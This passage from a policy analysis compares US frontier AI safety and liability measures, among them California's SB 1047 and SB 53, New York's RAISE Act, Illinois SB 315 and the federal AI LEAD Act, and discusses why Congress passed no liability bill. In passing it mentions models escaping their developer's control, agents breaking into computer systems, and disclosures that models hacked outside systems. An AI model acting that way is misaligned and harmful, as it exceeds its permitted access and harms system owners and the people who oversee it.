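SB 1047 was more thorough than the AI LEAD Act in two respects. It voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to its customers, whereas the AI LEAD Act might let the developer in Case C demand reimbursement from the hospital supplier. It also required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would prevent the state from collecting. Otherwise, a developer could have put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets to limit what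 the state could collect.

The bill was also stricter about open-weight models. A developer's duties extended to copies that other people modified, unless those people did enough further training to become developers themselves. If the man in Case B had downloaded a model and cheaply removed its safeguards, the original developer would still have had to show that it took reasonable care to prevent this.

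Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* lists the bill as failed. Newsom objected that a law that applied only to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

### SB 53: publish a plan and follow it

Exactly one year later, on the day Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, Newsom signed SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025). The law still uses the 10^26 threshold, so his objection to SB 1047 applies to it too. Its heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

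A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law does not specify what the plan must say on each subject, so a developer could set a very high threshold for treating a model as dangerous and still comply.

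A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

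Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 has no enforceable duty of reasonable care and no ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. It includes a finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but findings do not create duties. Developers can also weaken their plans. They have 30 days after a change to publish the new plan and their reasons, so a developer could drop a test, release a model without running it and announce the change afterward.

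The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A company with $300 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

The law gives a private right to sue only to employees who work on serious safety risks and suffer retaliation for reporting them. It preserves everyone else's existing rights. These may include a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue if they lost money or property because of an illegal business practice, even when the law the business broke doesn't let them sue. But they can recover only what the company took from them. A subscriber might get her fees back, while the hospital in Case C could not recover its $10 million loss this way.

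### New York's retreat from a ban on dangerous releases

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was changed in a similar way after the legislature passed it. The June 2025 version prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. BillTrack50 lists maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

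Governor Kathy Hochul agreed on changes with lawmakers, signed that version on December 19, 2025, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In a memorandum, she objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

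Her objection was fair, because "unreasonable risk" does not specify which tests a developer should run. But negligence law has always used standards like this, and a regulator could have added detail. The amendments instead let each developer write its own standard, which may be more specific but may also be less demanding.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* removes the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. It uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk.

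New York is stricter than California in some ways. A developer's plan must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, and the developer must report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. Operating without a current statement can cost $1,000 a day. This is registration rather than licensing, because the office does not decide whether a model is safe.

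The Act expressly creates no private right of action for violations, but it preserves rights under other laws. It also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, as the developer in Case B surely would. The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Illinois: mandatory audits and two bills on liability

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its penalties match New York's, and it creates no private right of action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

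Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, barred auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and prohibited payments that depended on the audit's results. It also required auditors to report any material departure from the law's requirements, and developers then to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

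Two other Illinois bills would have changed who pays for injuries. According to Fortune (2026), SB 3261, which Anthropic supported, would have made AI developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, including through self-harm. If families could have won damages without proving carelessness or a defect, the bill would have gone further than the AI LEAD Act.

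OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have done the reverse. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* describes a bill that would shield frontier developers from liability for critical harms if they did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly and met other conditions. If the shield applied in Case B, the victims' families would have needed to prove more than ordinary carelessness to recover. Experts told Fortune that the bill was unlikely to pass.

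SB 3444 would have protected developers from the most expensive claims. An insurance requirement would have addressed the risk of bankruptcy better, because insurers would have paid the victims.

### How the measures differ

The table compares the state measures with the Romney bill, S. 5616, and the AI LEAD Act.

| Measure | Developers covered | Harm covered | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Suits by injured people |
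|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage from certain causes | Take reasonable care; follow own safety protocol | State attorney general | 10% of compute cost, then 30%; requires harm or an imminent threat | No new claim |
| California SB 53, signed 2025 | Over 10^26 operations; most duties require $500 million in revenue | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Publish and follow a plan; report incidents within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No new claim |
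| New York RAISE Act, as amended 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan; report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general; state office for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Expressly no new claim |
| Illinois SB 315, signed 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan; report incidents; hire an auditor | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Expressly no new claim |
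| S. 5616, expired 2025 | Over 10^26 operations; general-purpose or weapons-related | Weapons and cyber risks to national security; no minimum size | Run a federal evaluation; meet federal standards; obey release bans | Commerce Department and US Attorney General | $1 million a day; 10 years in prison for knowingly deploying a banned model | Not mentioned |
| AI LEAD Act, pending | Developers of almost any software | Any size, including injury to one person | Take reasonable care; keep express promises; avoid dangerous defects | US and state attorneys general; individuals | Civil penalties with no stated amount | New federal claim |

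The designs differ most in what the enforcer has to prove. Under the three enacted state laws, the attorney general must show that a developer failed to publish or report something, made a false statement or broke its own plan, regardless of whether the model was safe. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could also have argued that a developer's plan was inadequate. S. 5616 would have had the Commerce Department judge safety before release. A claimant under the AI LEAD Act would have to link a defect, carelessness or a broken promise to her own injury.

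A developer can therefore satisfy one law and violate another. It could comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak plan and following it exactly, even if the Commerce Department would have banned its model and a jury would find the design careless. So a federal version of the state laws would not replace a liability law. The AI LEAD Act would not replace the state laws either, because it does not require developers to report dangerous incidents that injure nobody.

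### A developer ignores its plan for 60 days

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion spends $200 million on computing power to train a frontier model. The developer's published plan promises that outside experts will test each model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that the company will monitor users for signs of hacking. It releases the model without the test and does no monitoring for 60 days. In one version, nobody is hurt, and in the other, a cyberattack that used the model causes $1 billion of damage.

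The table treats the 60 days as one violation and the developer's first, except under S. 5616, which sets a daily fine.

| Measure | Maximum penalty with no harm | Maximum penalty with $1 billion of harm | Compensation under the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $0, or $20 million if the violation posed an imminent threat to public safety | $20 million | Attorney general could seek damages; payment to victims unclear |
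| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | None |
| RAISE Act | $1 million | $1 million | None |
| S. 5616 | $0 for ignoring the plan; $60 million if this also broke federal standards | The same | None |
| AI LEAD Act | $0 | No amount stated | Up to $1 billion, if claimants prove their case |

Under SB 1047, ignoring the plan would have been illegal from the first day, but the compute-based penalty would have applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, or theft of or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If the cyberattack would have succeeded even with the test and the monitoring, the violation would not have caused the damage. Without harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could still have asked a court to order the company to follow its plan.

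SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such requirement. Their maximum penalty does not rise with the damage, although a court could set a penalty closer to the maximum for a severe violation. The figures for Illinois would match New York's once Illinois's planning duty begins in 2028. A developer that failed to report the cyberattack could owe a separate penalty. However, the definition of catastrophic risk requires more than $1 billion of damage, so the developer could argue that it did not have to report a loss of exactly $1 billion with nobody hurt.

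S. 5616 did not require developers to follow their own plans. A developer that skipped the promised test would have violated the bill only if the federal evaluation or the government's red-teaming standards also included that test. The fine could then have reached $60 million.

The AI LEAD Act does not require a plan. Claims under the Act require harm, so even the US Attorney General probably could not sue during the 60 days if nobody was hurt. After the cyberattack, the victims would have to prove one of the Act's four grounds. The broken plan would help them show carelessness but would not establish liability by itself.

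If a court counted each of the 60 days as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $60 million under SB 53 and $178 million under the RAISE Act ($1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 59). SB 1047 would have allowed $3.56 billion, almost 18 times the cost of training the model, if the harm requirement was met for each day.

Courts would probably reject daily counting in New York. The RAISE Act sets a daily fine for operating without a disclosure statement, which suggests that the legislature would have specified daily counting for the larger penalties if it had wanted it. A stronger argument is that each broken promise is a separate violation. The developer broke its promises about the test and the monitoring, so it could owe $2 million in California and $4 million in New York.

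Even these amounts may not deter a large company. Suppose following the plan would have cost the developer $8 million in delayed sales and staff time. Breaking both promises and paying California's maximum fine would save it $6 million. If breaking them also adds a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected damages are $10 million, more than the cost of compliance. Liability to victims could therefore influence the company more than the fine, provided that it can pay and expects the victims to win. But the fine has an advantage if victims would struggle to prove causation, because the attorney general does not have to prove any harm.

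### The state laws in the three test cases

None of the state frontier laws covers **Case A**. The chatbot injured one boy, far below the thresholds of more than 50 people or mass casualties. Even if the same app injured 60 children, the separate conversations would probably not count as a "single incident". SB 3261 would have covered the boy because it included self-harm by children. Among the measures in the comparison table, only the AI LEAD Act would give his family a new claim.

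SB 53 could still help the family slightly if the underlying model is a frontier model. The developer's transparency report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. If the report listed a restriction against companion apps for children and the developer knowingly supplied the app company anyway, the family could cite the report to argue that the developer understood the danger.

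Legislators wrote these laws for catastrophes like **Case B**. The model gave the man expert-level help with a biological weapon. The laws' exclusion for information publicly available elsewhere probably does not protect the developer, because the model solved problems the man had been unable to solve without it.

If the developer followed a weak plan, it would owe no penalty in California, New York or Illinois for failing to prevent the attack. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that a reasonable developer would have done more, and could have sought damages. The families' own claims would rest on state tort law or, if Congress passed it, the AI LEAD Act.

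The harm in **Case C** is far below the laws' property thresholds, but the developer may still have to report it. The hospital's $10 million loss is 1% of the threshold in SB 53 and 2% of the one in SB 1047. But SB 53 requires developers to report a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", with no minimum number of people. If one emergency patient was injured because the computers went down, the developer would probably have to report the break-in within 15 days, or within 72 hours in New York. If the hospital lost only money, the developer probably would not have to report it.

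SB 1047 would have covered more of Case C. Developers would have had to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm because a model did something a user had not requested, even if nobody was hurt. The bill's penalty clause would also have applied to property damage of any size. If the developer had unreasonably failed to guard against large cyberattacks, and the same failure had led to the hospital break-in, the attorney general could have sought the full 10% penalty. The hospital would still have had to sue under other law.

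### How a safety plan could become evidence

None of the enacted laws stops a victim from using a published plan in an ordinary negligence case. Suppose the plan in Case B promised that outside biologists would test every model before release, and the developer skipped the test. The families could use the plan to show that the developer had foreseen the danger and considered the test practical. Similar promises in two competitors' plans would be evidence of what a reasonable company does.

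Courts generally let juries see a company's internal rules but do not treat them as the legal standard of care. Otherwise, a company whose rules were stricter than the law requires could be worse off than one with no rules. SB 1047 would similarly have made the quality of a plan and the developer's compliance with it relevant but not conclusive.

SB 53 may give the families a stronger argument because it requires a large developer to comply with its plan. A developer that breaks its plan also violates the statute, so the families could argue negligence per se, as victims might have done under the Romney bill. In California, negligence per se creates only a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

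The families would point to SB 53's findings, which mention biological attacks, to show that the law was meant to protect people like them. The developer would answer that the legislature's stated intent was "to create more transparency", and that a promise written by a company should not become the standard of care for the public. A court could reasonably accept either argument. Even if the families won this point, they would still have to prove that running the skipped test would have made a difference.

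Victims may also have trouble obtaining the full record. Developers can redact their published plans to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and all three states exempt incident reports from public records requests. Those exemptions do not expressly prevent the families' lawyers from demanding the developer's own copies in discovery. In California, the developer must keep redacted material for five years, so it might no longer exist if a family sued in the sixth year. Illinois's audit reports could provide some of this evidence if an auditor had already noted the missing test.

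A plan could matter in two further ways if Congress passed the AI LEAD Act. First, a statement in the plan that a model refuses to help design pathogens might be an express warranty. A promise to test the model is a weaker basis for a warranty claim because it describes what the company does, not how the product performs. Second, the families could argue that SB 53 is a "product safety statute" and that breaking the plan therefore made the model defective. The developer would answer that the law's duties concern plans and reports.

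A developer that followed its plan could cite it in its defense, but none of the three laws makes compliance a safe harbor.

The possibility of lawsuits gives developers a reason to promise as little as they can. A promise to "consider outside testing where appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise that outside biologists will test every model. New York's requirement that developers describe their safety measures in detail may limit this. SB 1047 was more direct, requiring each protocol to be objective and specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. A state could add that requirement to its existing law without reviving SB 1047's duty of reasonable care.

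## Why no general federal AI liability bill advanced

California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws in 2025 and 2026, while the general liability bills in Congress stayed in committee, as most bills do. In the 118th Congress, senators introduced more than 5,600 bills and House members introduced thousands more, and Congress enacted 274 laws. It is harder to explain why liability proposals with prominent sponsors from both parties never received a committee vote when several other AI bills did.

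Some causes are documented. Cruz's objection in December 2023 stopped the Senate from passing the Section 230 bill by unanimous consent, and the Romney bill expired when its Congress ended. Most of the other explanations are inferred, because a committee chair can leave a bill off the agenda without giving a reason.

The table compares seven bills. The second column gives the time left in the two-year Congress when the sponsors introduced each one.

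| Bill | Time left | Who could bring a case, and against whom | Furthest step by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | 18½ months | Injured people with a claim under other law, against AI companies | Referred to committee |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill, S. 3312 | 13½ months | Commerce Department, mainly against companies that use AI | Approved by committee |
| Romney bill, S. 5616 | 15 days | Federal government, against developers | Referred to committee |
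| TAKE IT DOWN Act | 23½ months | Prosecutors, against people who publish images; Federal Trade Commission, against platforms | Became law |
| DEFIANCE Act | 19 months | People shown in sexual deepfakes, mainly against other individuals | Passed Senate |
| AI LEAD Act | 15 months | Injured people and the government, mainly against developers | Referred to committee |
| GUARD Act | 14 months | US and state attorneys general, against chatbot companies | Approved by committee |

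The four bills that advanced either left enforcement to the government or mainly targeted individuals. The two that would have helped injured people sue AI companies stayed in committee. This pattern suggests allowing private lawsuits against companies was an obstacle, but seven bills are too few to prove it. Three of the four bills that advanced also protect children or victims of sexual images, and members of both parties might have supported them for that reason, regardless of who enforced them.

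### Late bills and frameworks that never became bills

A framework must be introduced as a bill before Congress can vote on it, and a bill introduced near the end of a Congress has little time to advance. Hawley and Blumenthal published their framework almost 16 months before the 118th Congress ended, but never introduced a bill that combined its licensing requirement with its general right to sue. Romney's group took eight months to turn its framework into a bill. By then only 15 days remained in the Congress, including Christmas, so a committee had almost no chance to hold a hearing. The late introduction is enough to explain why the Romney bill failed in that Congress.

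Timing does not appear to have been the main problem, because bills introduced earlier did not consistently do better. The Section 230 bill had more time than the Thune–Klobuchar bill and got less far. The AI LEAD Act and the GUARD Act provide stronger evidence. Hawley introduced the GUARD Act a month after the AI LEAD Act, and both went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which approved the GUARD Act unanimously and took no vote on the AI LEAD Act.

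A bill can also be introduced late because it has weak support. Romney was about to leave the Senate and described his bill as a starting point for discussion, so he probably did not expect it to pass. The deadline cannot explain why Congress had still not passed a version of the bill two years later, even though the other four sponsors stayed in office.

### Divided committee jurisdiction

No single congressional committee handles all AI policy. In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues, gave this as a reason for working alongside the usual committees. A general liability bill can concern both the Judiciary Committee, which handles civil lawsuits, and the Commerce Committee, which handles Section 230 and most technology policy. Solender reported that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has privately proposed a bipartisan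 select committee on AI to his party's leaders.

Divided jurisdiction should cause the most trouble for a proposal that combines several kinds of regulation. This is consistent with what happened to the Hawley–Blumenthal framework, whose sponsors later put testing and liability in separate bills that went to different committees. However, neither senator is on record as giving jurisdiction as the reason.

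Divided committee jurisdiction does not explain why the AI LEAD Act stalled. The bill went only to the Judiciary Committee, where Durbin was the senior Democrat and Hawley was a member. Congress can also pass bills that span several committees' jurisdictions when its leaders want to, as it did with the $280 billion semiconductor and research law of 2022.

### Leaders' priorities and the 2024 roadmap

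Schumer's working group held three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023 and nine forums that fall, including one on privacy and liability. More than 150 experts took part. The group published the resulting roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on May 15, 2024.

According to its liability paragraph, the varying autonomy of AI products makes legal responsibility hard to assign. The paragraph recommends that committees consider whether new standards are needed, or existing ones clarified, for developers, deployers or users, and how to enforce them. It does not propose a duty of care, a private right of action or a bill.

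The group was much more specific on other subjects. It wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI innovation, and it supported a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law". It told committees to write legislation on online child sexual abuse material that would cover AI-generated images. It also named several bills it wanted Congress to pass or build on, none of them about liability. One was the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to shared computing power and data.

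*The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reported criticism of the Senate AI roadmap for its focus on innovation and lack of detail. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) found some praise from industry, including from IBM's chief executive. The law firm Mintz still considered comprehensive AI legislation unlikely in that Congress (*Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda*, 2024).

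The roadmap is good evidence that Senate leaders had not decided whether a liability law was necessary. But their endorsement did not guarantee passage, so a liability bill might have failed even with it. The roadmap supported considering legislation on intimate images and deepfakes, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law a year later. It also supported the CREATE AI Act and a comprehensive privacy law, but the 118th Congress ended without passing either.

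Party control does not explain the leaders' caution. Democrats held the Senate majority throughout 2023 and 2024, and Durbin chaired the Judiciary Committee. He introduced the AI LEAD Act only in September 2025, when Democrats were in the minority and he could no longer schedule a markup.

### The Thune–Klobuchar bill of 2024

Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* in November 2023 with six other senators, for a total of four Republicans and four Democrats. Despite the word "accountability" in its title, the bill gave injured people no right to sue.

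As introduced, the bill had three tiers of duties:

- Websites and apps that showed users content from generative AI would have had to tell them so.
- Organizations using "high-impact" systems, which make important decisions about housing, jobs, credit, education, health care or insurance, would have had to file transparency reports.
- Organizations using "critical-impact" systems, such as those that run critical infrastructure or support criminal justice, would have had to assess the risks and certify that their systems met federal testing standards.

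The version that the Commerce Committee approved gave enforcement to the secretary of commerce, who could have fined each violation up to $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product, whichever was greater. An organization that intentionally broke the rules could have lost permission to use such systems. The clause on fines covers organizations that deploy AI but does not mention developers, some of whom would have had to disclose information.

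The bill would have done little in the three test cases. In Case A, the app might have had to tell the boy that AI wrote its messages. A general-purpose model that helped a terrorist, or an agent that collected prices, would probably not have counted as a high-impact or critical-impact system.

The bill's modest demands were part of its appeal. In a 2024 statement from his office, John Thune called for basic rules that would protect consumers and "limit government intervention". The conservative Heritage Foundation praised the bill as narrowly targeted and said it avoided "innovation-killing overregulation". Leaving out private lawsuits may have helped the bill through committee, but neither statement mentions them.

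The committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024, but did not formally report it to the Senate until December 18, according to the action history on Bill Sponsor. That left 16 days before the Congress ended, and the full Senate never voted on the bill.

The bill's failure suggests that private lawsuits were not the only obstacle. It had no private claim, sponsors from both parties and committee approval, but it still did not pass. Thune gained considerable control over the Senate's schedule when he became majority leader in January 2025, yet even he could not easily pass a moderate AI bill of his own. In September 2026 he was working with Klobuchar on another bill that built on the 2024 one, but he told reporters "we'll see" whether it would get "any traction", according to Roll Call.

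### Competition with China

Opponents of regulation have cited competition with China as a reason. Cruz used this argument against the Section 230 bill in 2023. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its "edge to China", and Senator Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly made a similar point at Hawley's hearing on rogue agents. President Trump described the race as one with no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

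Concern about Chinese competition should produce more opposition to rules that delay a release, such as licensing, than to compensation after someone is hurt. In October 2026, the White House favored lawsuits over new rules, which fits that prediction. The concern applies less clearly to liability because a Chinese developer that sold its product in the United States would face the same claims, and the AI LEAD Act includes provisions to make foreign developers easier to sue. But American companies would still bear most of the cost if they had most of the American customers, and Chinese rivals could grow in other countries without that cost.

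Several supporters of regulation were just as worried about China as its opponents were. Romney's group called its bill the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, and Hawley's 2023 outline combined lawsuits and licensing with measures against China. The House also passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2, although the act placed new duties on American platforms. Members evidently accepted some burdens on technology companies despite concerns about competition, but they did not agree on whether the harms from AI were serious enough to justify general liability.

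### Lobbying and election spending

AI companies and their leaders spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in contributions to industry-affiliated super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give directly to candidates. The donors included OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

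The donors disagreed about regulation, so the total does not measure opposition to liability. Of the two largest super PAC networks, Leading the Future generally opposed strict AI rules and Public First supported them. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm mainly aimed to block state AI rules and punish the legislators behind them.

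Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to a summary of his figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million (42%) went to supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. He lost his primary in June, which other politicians could easily have taken as a warning.

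Companies also lobbied Congress directly. OpenAI told Roll Call that it had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties on AI safety policy. It said it wanted federal legislation to raise safety standards but did not say what it had told members about liability.

The clearest sign of industry influence is Moran's remark that the Romney bill's sponsors had listened to the technology industry, among others, while drafting a bill that was weaker than their framework. That remark links industry to the bill's contents, but no comparable statement explains why the Section 230 bill or the AI LEAD Act did not advance.

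The evidence that lobbying decided which bills advanced is mixed. In the table, bills that were costly to AI companies generally failed, while bills aimed at individuals did better. The 2025 data bill, which could cost a developer billions of dollars, also failed to progress. However, the GUARD Act passed its committee 22 to 0 even though it would keep minors off AI companions and expose companies to large penalties. Companies have also supported some liability measures. OpenAI backed the DEFIANCE Act, under which its users would be more likely to be sued than the company, and Anthropic supported an Illinois bill that would have made developers liable for harm to children.

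Money spent on the 2026 elections also cannot explain why bills did not advance in 2023 and 2024, though ordinary lobbying might. Leading the Future became more cautious, too. Bot Mutiny reported that by October 26 the group had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million in cash.

Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost, including their biggest general election bet, a candidate in South Carolina (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. The money may still have had an effect earlier, because members of Congress did not know the results when they were deciding what to support in September, but the losses make the threat of super PAC spending less frightening in 2027.

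### Whether existing tort law is enough

Senators had little reason to spend time on a liability bill if they thought state courts could handle the cases. The 2024 roadmap left open whether new standards were needed. In September 2026, Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argued for relying on existing liability law.

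Paul Ohm, who urged Congress at the September hearing to make AI developers strictly liable, also praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles to new situations. These positions are compatible because courts can adapt negligence law to AI agents and still deny compensation when a developer was careful.

Satisfaction with existing law was probably not the main reason for inaction. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act to address sexual deepfakes even though nearly every state already had a law against sharing intimate images without consent. The Senate then passed the DEFIANCE Act on the same subject. Congress was willing to add federal rules to a subject that states already covered when its members agreed on what to prohibit.

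### The view that not legislating was the right result

One can argue that Congress was right to wait for judges to decide real cases. Courts can adjust a rule as they learn how a product works, whereas a statute can stay in force long after its assumptions are outdated.

The Section 230 bill is an example of that risk. In 2023 its sponsors were mainly thinking of chatbots that wrote harmful text. Three years later senators were holding hearings on agents that broke into computer systems, a problem the bill would not have addressed. The AI LEAD Act also has drafting problems, including a definition that covers almost all software.

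Waiting also lets states try different rules. If Illinois's audits work badly, other states can choose not to require them, but a mistake in a permanent federal law such as the proposed FRONTIER Act would affect the whole country.

Waiting for court decisions leaves people who are injured in the meantime with rights that depend on where they live. Settlements such as the one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* also end cases before an appeals court can set a precedent. Waiting is particularly unsuitable for Case B, because the first lawsuit would follow a biological attack.

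The argument for waiting is therefore more convincing for ordinary injuries than for catastrophes, and it was more convincing in 2023 than after three more years of incidents. It also concerns whether Congress was right to wait, not how it came to do so. No committee rejected the AI LEAD Act after debating it and finding its definitions too broad. A markup would have given senators a chance to fix those definitions.

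### The dispute over state laws

Beginning in 2025, much of the negotiation in Congress was about whether to block state AI laws, from the ten-year moratorium the Senate rejected to the Obernolte–Trahan and duty-of-care drafts of 2026.

Direct evidence shows that this dispute reduced support for bills. Roll Call reported that preemption had made the Obernolte–Trahan bill unpopular with some AI safety advocates and certain Democrats. Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, said she opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Republicans needed Democratic votes in the Senate, so they could not ignore such objections.

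But this dispute became serious only in 2025, so it cannot explain why bills failed in the previous Congress. It should also have been less of an obstacle to bills that leave state law alone, yet the AI LEAD Act, which expressly lets states provide stronger protection, still did not advance.

The dispute over state laws may have hurt the AI LEAD Act indirectly. Companies and their allies wanted relief from state laws and were more likely to accept federal duties in exchange for it. The bill preserved state laws, so it offered them nothing in return. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference, since the bargaining took place mostly in private.

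The main compromise of 2026, the Obernolte–Trahan draft, also omitted liability and left injury claims to state courts. Trahan later put developer liability in a separate proposal, the CLAIM Act. Separating the two made the compromise simpler, but it also let members support a federal AI law without deciding who should pay for injuries.

### The alarm of September 2026

Congress often acts after a crisis. Solender pointed to the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that passed after the COVID pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The gun safety law passed about a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. If a lack of urgency had been the main reason Congress had not acted on AI, it should have made rapid progress in September 2026.

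Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and companies had disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. Members of both parties responded with concern and more proposals. Lieu, for example, promoted a bill with Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas to require a "kill switch" in powerful models.

On September 15 Roll Call reported that no bill seemed to have a "critical mass" of support. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution ready for a vote. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch that day. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, disagreed with Trump's description of AI danger as a hoax, but he wanted the industry to write rules first and Congress to make some of them law later.

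House Speaker Johnson said AI companies "can self-police", and President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson's opposition made a bill unlikely to reach the House floor, and Trump's opposition meant it would probably have needed enough votes to override a veto. Their opposition is the best-documented reason nothing passed that fall.

The president's position does not fully explain why no general liability bill advanced between 2023 and 2025. Joe Biden, who was president in 2023 and 2024, had used an executive order to make developers of powerful models report to the government, yet no such bill came close to passing Congress in those years. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress did enact in 2025, had White House support that the liability bills lacked. First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it, and President Donald Trump wanted to sign it.

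### The companies' White House commitments

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and the companies that signed were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for his company, and Elon Musk signed for xAI.

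The companies promised to maintain "robust internal controls" and to have an independent auditor assess whether they worked. Each company would also set up a board committee to review the reports. Rugaber and colleagues reported that some companies were already doing some of this or had previously promised to. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

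The agreement did not create fines, a regulator with legal powers or a right to sue. Alex Pascal, the executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that reducing AI's risks would take "robust legal liability", regulation and changes to the competition among developers. In Case C, the hospital could not sue the developer just for breaking its promise to hire an auditor, but it could try to use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence suit, as victims might use the safety plans that state laws require.

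The agreement gave opponents of legislation a reason to say that companies were already regulating themselves. But it also included the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, which could make a later law on audits easier to pass. That law would not be a liability law unless Congress also let injured people sue. Democratic Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey said at the hearing the next day there was a growing understanding that voluntary commitments were not enough.

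### Democrats' plans for 2027

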